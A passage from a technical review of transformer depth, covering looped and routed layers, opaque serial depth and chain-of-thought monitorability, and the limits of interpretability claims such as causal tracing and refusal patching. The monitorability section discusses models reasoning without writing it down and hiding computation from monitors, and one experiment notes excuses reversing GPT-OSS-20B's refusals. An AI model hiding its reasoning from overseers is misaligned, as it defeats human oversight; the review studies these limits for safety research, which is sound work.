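| All 4 layers run six times | 4 | 24 | 2.12 | 33.8% |

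Looping helped the four-layer model on every measure. In the 12-layer model, it improved reasoning scores but slightly worsened prediction of ordinary text, even though looping doubled the number of layers run. Repetition therefore seems to help certain kinds of computation rather than improve the model in general.

Grown and looped models also shared several internal features. Their residual streams grew more slowly than the ordinary model's, their late layers had more influence on later positions, and their predictions kept changing until closer to the final layer. The contribution of attention rose and fell every four layers, and in two of the models, one layer in each group of four drew directly on most of the earlier layers. Repeating the same layers makes such a cycle almost inevitable in a looped model, but in the grown model it survived training that could have erased it. Kapl and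 colleagues take these similarities as support for a common form of iterative computation, though they don't show that the shared features cause the better reasoning scores.

In the model that ran four layers six times, swapping even a single layer in the middle did much more damage than in the ordinary or grown model. Looping only the middle, with separate layers at both ends, restored the usual robustness. The four repeated layers may be more sensitive to swaps because they have to do the work of a whole model on every pass, and so become more specialised than neighbouring layers in a larger stack.

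Models grown by copying layers during training could benefit from loops they had not been trained with. Running a block of four middle layers again as much as doubled their accuracy at copying words. The first repetition helped most, two usually gave the highest accuracy, and more than two often reduced it. The ordinary model rarely benefited, so growing a model this way seems to make a block better able to work on its own output.

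### A different path for each input

Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, searched for a separate path through an existing model's layers for each question. Their search could skip or repeat groups of up to four layers, and it tried 200 changes per question without altering any weights. It found a shorter path that still gave the right answer for more than 75% of the questions a model already answered correctly, and a path that corrected the answer for more than 60% of those it had answered wrongly.

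The program was given the right answer and rewarded paths that produced it, so these figures show what a search can find, not what a model could achieve on new questions. Ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 94% of the time. On ARC-Challenge, all four Llama models ended at 98.2% after starting between 20.8% and 69.0%, which suggests that the search often found the right option by chance. The gains on mathematics are more interesting because the answers are harder to guess. On the hardest problems, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B rose from 12.4% to 47.8%.

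A practical system has to choose its path through the layers without knowing the answer, and in *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained models that do so. For each window of tokens, a small router picks each of the middle layers from a shared library, using only the text before that window (or the first token, for the first window). It can pick the same layer several times or not at all. In models trained on ten languages, the paths differed by language but were similar for languages written in the Latin alphabet.

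The team also trained models to solve mazes with five strategies that differ only in the order in which they visit the cells. During training, only the router received the name of the strategy. When the team removed the name and forced the model to follow the typical routing path for one strategy, the model used that strategy nearly 100% of the time. The routing path therefore controls how the model solves the maze. The training setup makes this less surprising, because at the start of each solution, the path was the rest of the model's only source of information about which strategy to use. The result also doesn't show that each layer carries out one step of the strategy, since the model runs through its layers many times while writing out the cells.

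In such a model, "layer 10" can mean the tenth layer to run or a particular layer in the library, and the same library layer may run early for one text and late for another. The function a library layer computes also changes slightly depending on when it runs, because the model adjusts the layer's normalised inputs with a learned scale and offset that differ from step to step.

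## Does depth still limit how much a model can reason without writing it down?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers check it for signs that a model is about to do something harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends the practice but calls it imperfect and possibly fragile.

Part of the case for it rests on depth. If the layers allow only a limited number of steps in a row, a model that needs more steps has to write some of them down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give this idea a formal basis. The argument runs as follows:

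1. Within one forward pass (one run through the layers), information moves up the stack or across to later positions, but never down.
2. The steps that lead to one token can therefore form a chain only as long as the architecture allows.
3. A result from the top of the stack gets back to the bottom only as a token that the model has written.
4. Some tasks need a longer chain of steps than one pass allows.
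5. A model that solves such a task by itself must pass intermediate results through its text.

In the earlier three-layer grid, a path could run from A0 to A1, then to B2 and C3, crossing three columns and passing through three layers. With a thousand columns, the longest path would still pass through only three layers. A longer prompt gives a model more room to work in parallel without increasing the number of layers a path can pass through.

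This argument depends only on execution order, one of the five claims in "depth is time". It holds even if layers use different coordinates, take large steps or don't use their neighbours' output. Suppose the top 40 layers of an 80-layer model didn't use each other's output. They could all run in parallel, and the longest chain would be 41 layers, well within the limit of 80. Weak coupling between layers, such as Csordás and colleagues found in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, therefore doesn't undermine the argument.

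The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that, all else being equal, developers should prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until interpretability methods offer similar insight.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The claim that some tasks need more steps than one pass allows comes from complexity theory. Theorists describe a computation as a circuit of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of its longest path from input to output.

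Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied transformers whose number of layers stays the same as the input grows. If such a model stores each number with a fixed number of bits, a fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can reproduce its answer, and the circuit's size grows polynomially with the input. Such circuits can't tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A model whose precision grows slowly with the input can do more, but for at least one standard number format, a fixed-depth circuit with a slightly richer set of gates can still reproduce its answer.

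A chain of thought removes this limit. With $T$ written tokens, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with about $T$ gates can solve. In the proof, each token records the output of one gate. Attention fetches that gate's two inputs from the text, and the MLP computes the result. Once the model has written the result down, the next token can use it from the first layer onwards.

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
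|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of fixed-depth circuits |
| About $\log n$ | Still only those problems |
| About $n$ | Everything that circuits with about $n$ gates can solve |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Everything that circuits of polynomial size can solve |

In this theory, a very short chain adds nothing because a circuit can check every possible chain in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. For example, ten tokens with two options each allow only 1,024 chains. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly concludes that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, while a linear number helps on sequential problems.

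Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine a series of shuffles of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the level of guessing. Models that could write down each intermediate arrangement solved the task with few layers. As a control, the team trained other models to predict the intermediate arrangements without letting them read the results back. These models still failed, so the benefit came from having the results in the text, not just from the extra training information.

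The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't establish how long a problem a 60-layer model can handle. The one about shuffles also depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture. Combining 1,024 shuffles one after another takes 1,023 steps, but combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds. The number of steps a person would write down can therefore be far larger than the depth a task requires.

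### Opaque serial depth

Applying the argument to a real model requires a way to count its steps. Layers are an awkward unit, because it isn't clear whether normalisation is a layer of its own, or whether attention should count for more than one matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth instead. Each of their gates either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of a network that computes the function $f$ is

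$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit that computes $f$, and $P$ is any path through it from input to output. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this condition, a huge table of every possible input and its output would count as a relatively shallow circuit.

Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, these points are the tokens, so it measures the depth of the computation that produces a single token. Writing a thousand tokens allows a much longer computation overall but leaves opaque serial depth essentially unchanged.

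Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable. Any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, however, and the network itself is such a circuit. Adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ levels, rounded up, because the gates can add pairs in parallel. For an MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output, the count is as follows:

| Part | Multiply | Add | Activation | Depth |
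|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, at the maximum text length:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
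| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 layers attend only to a window of 512 tokens, and each adds 169 to the bound. The other four attend to the whole text and add 181 each. The embedding, the final normalisation and the output matrix add another 48. Across the family, the bound is between 173 and 188 per layer, so it rises almost in proportion to the number of layers. Text length matters much less, since doubling it adds only 8 to the smallest model's bound.

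The team also wrote a program that calculates a bound automatically, though its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active parameters. The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower depth. But their example also had only 28 layers, compared with Gemma's 48, and they calculated its depth for a text of 512 tokens, compared with 128,000 for Gemma.

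#### What recurrence changes

The bound grows much faster if information can travel further without becoming text. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the number of entries in the state, $T$ the number of tokens, and $K$ the number of reasoning steps that the model doesn't write as text.

| Design | Order of the opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with a readable chain of thought | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
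| Recurrent layers that pass a state from token to token | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Final state fed back as the next input, instead of a token | $LK(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Memory that stores unreadable states between conversations | No limit set by $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

With the third design, a hundred unwritten steps allow a chain about a hundred times as long as a single pass allows. A looped model falls between this design and an ordinary transformer. Running a stack of 60 layers twice for each token gives about the same depth as 120 different layers.

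Some models that run recurrently are not very deep by this measure. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 sequential additions, but a circuit that adds pairs in parallel can get the same total in ten levels. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that Mamba, a design that replaces attention with a running state, can also be computed in parallel, with only moderately more depth than a comparable transformer.

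### A second way to count

Redwood Research proposes its own version of the measure.

| | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| One gate | Certain operations on two numbers, or a function of one | Any function of two 32-bit numbers |
| Size limit | Polynomial in the number of parameters | $10^{26}$ gates |
| Weighted mixtures of tokens, fed back as input | Readable | Opaque |
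| Bound for Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 1,954 |

Most of the gap between the two bounds comes from normalisation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count it as a series of extra steps, while Redwood's circuit does most of it in parallel with other work. Both definitions allow this parallel work, so the higher bound could be lowered without changing the definition. The definitions also allow different gates, which explains a smaller part of the gap. Multiplying two inputs by fixed weights, adding the products and applying ReLU takes three levels under the first definition and one under the second. A depth figure is therefore useful only for comparing models measured the same way. Redwood suggests that companies state depth as a multiple of an open model's depth.

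For a standard transformer, Redwood gives a rule of thumb:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\log_2 D + \log_2 T + 17)$$

With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 entries and 131,072 tokens, this comes to 6,880. Doubling the number of layers doubles the result, while doubling the width adds less than 5%. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters would be about twice as deep.

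The two groups also treat readability differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from its text, or looking at what training rewarded. Redwood counts tokens as readable if the model learned them from human material and developers have not changed the kind of data they represent. Redwood's figure stays the same even if later training turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Redwood accepts this so that a company can work out a design's depth before training it.

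### How much does the limit rule out?

The question became practical in September 2026, when Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's Astra model used recurrent depth (looped layers). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of its frontier models' computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* finds this reply reassuring, but also cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's concern that it would be equally true of a model whose number of loops was set low for now but easy to raise. Raschka notes that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, as extra ordinary layers would, but doesn't in itself suppress a chain of thought.

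A more basic objection, which also applies to ordinary transformers, is that a limit on depth is of much use only if it is very low. The essay quotes Geoffrey Irving, who found that the circuit complexity experts he asked shared this view. In the Gemma figures, the smallest model can read 32,768 tokens, and combining that many items in pairs takes 15 rounds. Each round may need several levels of gates, but the bound of 4,490 allows about 300 per round. The bound alone therefore leaves room for many calculations that look long when written out. A trained model may be unable to do most of them, but that would be because of what it has learned, and better training could fix it without adding a layer.

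Evidence from Astra supports the same conclusion. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* describes tests in which the model had to answer without writing any reasoning. It followed chains of up to ten lookups with perfect accuracy and scored 77.1% on competition mathematics. Including the numbers from 1 to 500 in the prompt as filler raised the mathematics score by 12.4 percentage points.

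The filler contains no intermediate results, and the model reads it along with the question. It adds 500 columns to the grid but no rows, so the gain must come almost entirely from more parallel work. However, filler lowered Astra's scores on one test of strategic reasoning, and Li and colleagues cite an older experiment in which a model that wrote only dots did no better than one that answered directly.

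The same study estimates that Astra, without a chain of thought, can complete half of the tasks that take people about 15 to 40 minutes. That range is very uncertain. Astra did so well on the existing tests that the researchers added ten imaginary ones with longer tasks and assumed it would score zero on each. This lowered the central estimate from 2.5 hours to about 19 minutes. Human working time also doesn't measure serial depth, since a task that takes a person an hour may consist mostly of steps that a computer can do in parallel.

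Unwritten reasoning also improves as models get better at predicting text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower perplexity before fine-tuning and some architecture changes both improve unwritten reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that it correlates strongly with perplexity. Models with lower perplexity are often deeper too, so the correlation alone doesn't separate the effect of better prediction from the effect of depth.

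#### The limit and what a model does below it

A model may not use all the steps its depth allows, and some of those steps have little to do with reasoning, so neither the number of layers nor the circuit depth measures how much reasoning took place. When Huginn answered school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, running its core 256 times instead of 32 gave no improvement. By Redwood's count, one repeated normalisation procedure adds 12,200 to the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each run works on just 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so Redwood regards the high figure as a flaw in its own definition of depth.

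The argument also gives no reason to expect short reasoning to appear in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Texas to Austin in a single forward pass, and Astra's ten lookups needed no written steps either. A model could make a short plan in the same way without writing it down. It can also do new hidden work at every token, although a result from the top layer can get back to the first layer only through what the model writes.

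Long reasoning has to leave some trace in the text, but the trace need not be clear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in theory hide a computation in ordinary-looking sentences. They also cite tests in which models that needed a chain of thought to do a task struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. Even a readable token records only an intermediate result, so a reader still has to infer how the model reached it.

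For these reasons, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to test how easily their most capable models, including unreleased ones, can reason without showing it in their text, in addition to having outside experts verify the models' depth. As an additional or alternative measure, Redwood suggests checking whether a new design improves unwritten reasoning more than its general gain in ability would predict.

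## Which conclusions about a model's internals survive?

Interpretability researchers commonly make six kinds of claims about layers. The only part of "depth is time" that holds for every transformer is that layers run in order, so any claim that assumes more than this requires separate evidence.

| Inference | What it needs beyond execution order | Verdict | Experiment that would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
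| "This fact is stored at layer k" | Common stages across wordings | Fails for a single layer, roughly holds for a range | Trace many wordings, then compare the same edit at other layers |
| "The model has decided by layer k" | Shared coordinates for lens readings, common stages for comparisons | Needs further evidence | Change the evidence after layer k, in both directions |
| "Syntax comes first, then meaning" | Common stages, and meaning that depends on syntax | Holds at most as a loose average trend | Remove syntax early and test meaning later, with matched examples |
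| "Feature A appears below feature B, so A leads to B" | Dependence of B's layer on A's | Fails from order alone | Patch the path from A to B, then change A in the original model |
| "The same relative depth is the same stage in two models" | Common stages | Useful only as a first guess | Align the models by an event measured in each |
| "The state is drawn to an attractor" | Shared coordinates and a fixed rule | Fails for ordinary models, testable in looped ones | Disturb the state and compare with a run that freezes later updates |

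### "This fact is stored at layer k"

The usual evidence for this claim comes from causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The method uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every internal state.
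2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved state, at one position and one layer.

The effect of that state is the probability it recovers:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, state restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

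Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues then restored a state while holding the MLPs above it, at the same position, at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, but states from higher layers kept most of theirs. The middle MLPs therefore add information about the subject that the lowest-layer states lack. This conclusion does not require depth to behave like time, because the experiment directly tests whether a state's effect depends on the MLPs above it.

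Researchers using causal tracing often restore the MLP outputs of five or ten neighbouring layers together, so the method does not single out one layer. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well.

To test whether an MLP can store a fact, they developed an editing method called ROME. It changes one weight matrix $W$ so that the vector $k$ for a subject produces a new output $v$:

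$$\hat{W} = W + (v - Wk)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k$ gives $\hat{W}k = v$, as intended. The matrix $C$ describes the layer's typical inputs and keeps the change to other facts small. On a test with 10,000 facts, the edited models gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2% before editing.

#### Editing works where tracing finds little

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, gets right. Editing methods usually target layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

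The researchers used regressions to see what predicted ROME's success:

| Predictor | Variation in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect at the edited layer | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest. But near-perfect edits don't fully explain the weak link, because it also appeared when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

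They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at other layers, and that many layers could store a given fact. They find this surprising because transformers don't work well when their layers are swapped arbitrarily. These observations conflict less than they seem to, because swapping neighbouring middle layers usually does little damage, and a vector that one layer adds stays in the residual stream for all later layers to read.

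*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that supports the idea of overriding. When GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in", "South" (for South Africa) first became the top token under the logit lens at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. The new answer therefore did not develop in the way the original had.

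A successful edit is also weak evidence of where a model implements behaviours other than factual recall. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in a model with 1,024 attention heads. They picked the 16 heads from which a classifier could best tell true answers from false ones. Simple edits worked much better on these heads than on random ones, but when the edits were optimised, random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. For 5 of the 24 heads they tried at random, editing that head alone matched the effect of fine-tuning across all the heads.

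#### The traced layer changes with the wording

A fact stored in one place should trace to the same layer however the prompt expresses it. Benz and colleagues found that it did not:

| Prompt | Layer found by tracing |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

The experiments covered only a few facts, and the results tended to fall in the same region of the model. This is more consistent with Meng and colleagues' account of a range of middle layers than with a single storage layer.

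Whether tracing helps with editing also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream worked over a much wider range of layers. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts share the same best layer for editing. That layer may therefore reflect the model as a whole more than where it keeps a particular fact.

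To claim that layer $k$ stores a fact, a researcher would have to trace the fact in many wordings and report how much the results vary. Erasing the fact at layer $k$ should then work better than equally well optimised attempts at other layers, and should leave related facts intact.

### "The model has decided by layer k"

A lens can show the final answer at layer $k$ even if later layers could still change it. Under a stricter definition, an answer counts as "decided" only when it no longer responds to changes in the evidence. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how much a comparison between models can depend on which definition is used.

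The experiments concern how models decide whether to refuse a harmful request. Reblitz-Richardson patched states between matched requests, either adding harmful content or removing it, and combined the effects into an asymmetry score. A positive score means adding harmful content moved the refusal decision more than removing it did.

| Layer patched | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
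| 16 | +0.82 | −0.20 | 1.03 |
| 12 | −0.28 | −0.54 | 0.26 |

At layer 16, Llama seemed to have a one-way latch that OLMo lacked, but most of this difference disappeared at layer 12, where removing harmful content still affected both models. In Llama, the removal reduced the tendency to refuse at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had almost no effect at layer 16, where it still had a strong effect in OLMo. Llama's refusal was apparently determined before layer 16, while OLMo's was not.

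The remaining 0.26 is hard to interpret. Reblitz-Richardson gives no margin of error for it, and the comparison covers only two models. Two measurements of how much removing harmful content affected Llama at layer 12 also gave −0.11 and −0.57, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment is stronger evidence that the layer-16 comparison was misleading than that the models are alike at layer 12.

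If an intervention doesn't change a model's answer, that doesn't always mean the model has decided, either. Suppose a model refuses a request with 99.9% probability and a patch lowers this to 98%. The patch may have weakened the case for refusal considerably, but the model still refuses. Reblitz-Richardson ran into this problem with GPT-OSS-20B. Adding incriminating text to the model's written reasoning made it refuse all 7 harmless requests, while adding text that excused the request didn't make it accept any of 7 harmful ones. Refusal looked irreversible, but stronger excuses later reversed 6 of 10 refusals.

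Recognising evidence is also separate from deciding. At the start of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, harmful and harmless requests were already easy to tell apart, but the model's decision was not yet fixed.

To test a claim that a model has its answer by layer $k$, researchers should use prompts on which the model is undecided, then change the evidence at every position that carries it, from layer $k$ onwards. If the claim is right, the answer should stay the same whether the change favours it or opposes it. A stable answer would show only that the model no longer depends on evidence from those positions. If the last position already holds "France" and "capital", changing the rest of the prompt may have no effect even though no layer has retrieved "Paris" yet. To show that the answer itself is present, researchers could replace the updates from later layers with their averages over many prompts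 and check that the model still outputs "Paris".

### "Syntax comes first, then meaning"

The best-known evidence for this order comes from BERT, a 2018 transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained classifiers to read eight kinds of linguistic information from its layers. One classifier could use only the embedding, the next could also use layer 1, and so on. The "expected layer" for each kind of information is the average layer number, weighted by how much adding each layer improved the classifier. This measure is much like Csordás and colleagues' depth score.

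Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software worked in a similar order.

The order held on average, but individual sentences could depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers first labelled Toronto as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation, here a sports team, only after the middle layers had identified Toronto as the object of "smoked".

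*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) re-examined the evidence. The expected layers correlated strongly with the proposed order, at 0.93. Tenney and colleagues had also measured which layers a classifier weighted most when it could use all of them. The correlation between that measure and the proposed order was only 0.32, which was not statistically significant.

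A high expected layer can also mean either that information appears late or that it is spread over many layers. If all the improvement comes evenly from layers 1 to 4, the expected layer is 2.5. If it comes evenly from layers 1 to 24, it is 12.5, even though the information starts to become readable at layer 1 in both cases. BERT's improvement on semantic tasks was spread out in roughly this way. For all eight tasks, the largest single improvement came within the first four layers. Niu and colleagues conclude that the results fit parallel "stripes" of syntactic and semantic information just as well as a sequence.

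#### The test examples can change the order

Some tasks need information from words that are far apart, and this affects where they seem to take place. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, grouped the test examples by the length of text needed for each answer. In an invented example, finding dependencies comes one layer before recognising names at either length:

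| Task | Layer, short examples | Layer, long examples | Share of short examples | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 2 | 5 | 20% | 4.4 |
| Names | 3 | 6 | 90% | 3.3 |

The averages suggest the opposite order, because the dependency test contains more long examples. The same reversal was possible with BERT's measured layers for these two tasks. Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different orders of seven tasks by changing the mix of lengths. Comparing tasks at the same length removes this problem, but the tasks may still differ in other ways.

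#### Newer models

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They compared about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of word classes but different meanings, and other pairs with the same meaning in different words. The similarity of the pairs with matching word classes stayed above 0.7 at every layer, on a scale where 0 means unrelated. The paraphrases were dissimilar in the early layers and most similar in the central ones.

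Meaning therefore becomes clearer after the first layers, but it doesn't replace syntax. Word choice could also explain part of the early difference, because sentences with the same grammatical pattern often share small words such as "we" and "the", while the paraphrases were deliberately worded differently.

Acevedo and colleagues also averaged the vectors of sentences with the same grammatical pattern and removed this shared component from each sentence's vector. This made the vectors of paraphrases less similar, while removing the component for meaning hardly affected the information about syntax. The asymmetry is consistent with the model using syntax to work out meaning, but the experiment doesn't test this, because they altered recorded vectors without running the later layers on them. It shows only how the two kinds of information overlap.

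In any case, a classifier's success at reading information from a model is a poor guide to whether the model uses that information. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 32 models, how well classifiers could read syntax from a model did not predict its performance on tests of syntax. Showing that meaning builds on syntax would require removing syntactic information at an early layer, running the rest of the model, and finding that it misunderstands sentences whose meaning depends on their grammar. Removing an equal amount of unrelated information would serve as a control.

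### "Feature A appears below feature B, so A leads to B"

If feature A is active at layer 10 and feature B at layer 14 of the same position, B cannot have caused A in that pass, because layer 10 runs first. But A may not have caused B either, since both could depend on something in layer 3.

Path patching tests the link itself. Let $h$ be the input to B's layer, $a$ the vector that A adds to the stream, and $a'$ what A adds on a different prompt. If $B(h)$ is how active B is, the direct effect of A is

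$$B(h) - B(h - a + a')$$

Everything else in $h$ stays the same, so any difference comes from A's own contribution. Researchers test an indirect route by letting chosen layers in between respond to the change while holding the others fixed.

The total effect can be misleading by itself, because a layer in between may cancel the direct effect, as in self-repair. But the number of routes soon grows too large to check them all. Nine layers lie between layers 10 and 20, and a route can go through or skip each one, which gives 512 routes at a single position.

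Attribution graphs estimate many links at once. Lindsey and colleagues used one to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku's path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Their replacement model was a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of all later ones:

$$\hat{m}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{k\to\ell}\, z_k$$

Here $\hat{m}_\ell$ is the estimated output of the MLP at layer $\ell$, $z_k$ lists how active the features at layer $k$ are, and $W_{k\to\ell}$ contains what those features write to layer $\ell$.

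A cross-layer transcoder merges repeated features. Suppose the MLPs in layers 10 to 14 each strengthen "Texas". With a separate dictionary of features for each layer, the graph might show a chain of five "Texas" features. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use one feature that reads at layer 10 and writes to all five layers. This makes the graph easier to read, and the repetition no longer looks like five steps of reasoning.

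The merging also removes information about depth. The graph can look the same whether the five MLPs worked independently or each depended on the one before it, so the number of links between two features doesn't show how many consecutive steps the original model took. The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

The graph is best treated as a hypothesis to test in the original model. Barez and colleagues likewise cover causal verification separately from circuit discovery. Swapping "Texas" for "California" was such a test, and its result supports the link far more strongly than the order of the layers does.

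### "The same relative depth is the same stage in two models"

The strongest support for this inference comes from closely related models. Tenney and colleagues found that linguistic tasks occupied about the same relative positions in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT. Csordás and colleagues found that linear maps between two Qwen models also worked best between layers at the same relative depth.

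The refusal experiments provide a counterexample. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B both have 32 layers. By layer 16, halfway through each model, Llama had nearly stopped responding to the removal of harmful content, but OLMo had not.

The layer with the largest effect can differ even between two versions of one model. *Moir* (2026), a paper on knowledge editing, includes causal tracing of three models before and after instruction tuning. In Qwen3, the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14, although tuning doesn't add layers, but the curve of effects across layers kept a similar shape. If layers 8 to 14 all have nearly the same effect, a small change can move the peak by six layers without moving the process much. Comparing whole curves would therefore be more reliable than comparing peaks.

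Aligning models by events is safer than aligning them by percentage of depth. For instance, a researcher could find the last layer in each model at which new evidence still changes the answer, then compare the models two layers before that point.

Another test is to translate a state from one model into the coordinates of the other and let the second model finish the computation. If this works best for a particular pair of layers, those layers probably hold similar information. The translation should be simple, because a flexible one could perform the missing steps, as the tuned lens can. Neither test requires the matching layers to be at the same relative depth.

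### "The state is drawn to an attractor"

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby states approach when the same rule runs repeatedly. An ordinary transformer applies a different rule in each layer and stops after the last one, so this definition doesn't apply to it. A looped model reuses the same layers, so it can have an attractor, and researchers can test for one by adding passes.

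The weaker claim that some layers reduce the effect of a disturbance can still hold in an ordinary model. Fernando and Guitchounts tried to move a model off its path and found mixed evidence for this claim. Such evidence is hard to interpret partly because differences can appear to shrink without any correction.

Suppose two residual streams of length 10 differ by a perpendicular vector of length 1. The angle between them is about 5.7 degrees. If later layers add the same updates to both until each has a length of about 40, the angle falls to about 1.4 degrees. The streams now look more alike, and normalisation will make the layers after that respond less to their difference, but the difference still has length 1 and none of the updates depended on it.

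Reblitz-Richardson had to correct an earlier paper for a similar reason. That paper had reported that early and late layers differed 7- to 15-fold in how much noise they could tolerate. Adjusting for the size of the activations reduced the difference to about twofold.

A few entries can also dominate the distance between states. In Reblitz-Richardson's measurements, one entry of the residual stream accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.4% in OLMo 3 7B. A plot that shows the Qwen model's states converging could therefore mostly reflect changes in that one entry.

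A suitable control disturbs the state at layer $k$ but makes all later layers add the same updates as in the original run, so the disturbance keeps its exact length to the end. If it ends up shorter when the layers respond normally, their responses have partly cancelled it. The disturbance should resemble differences that occur naturally, such as those between two wordings of a question.

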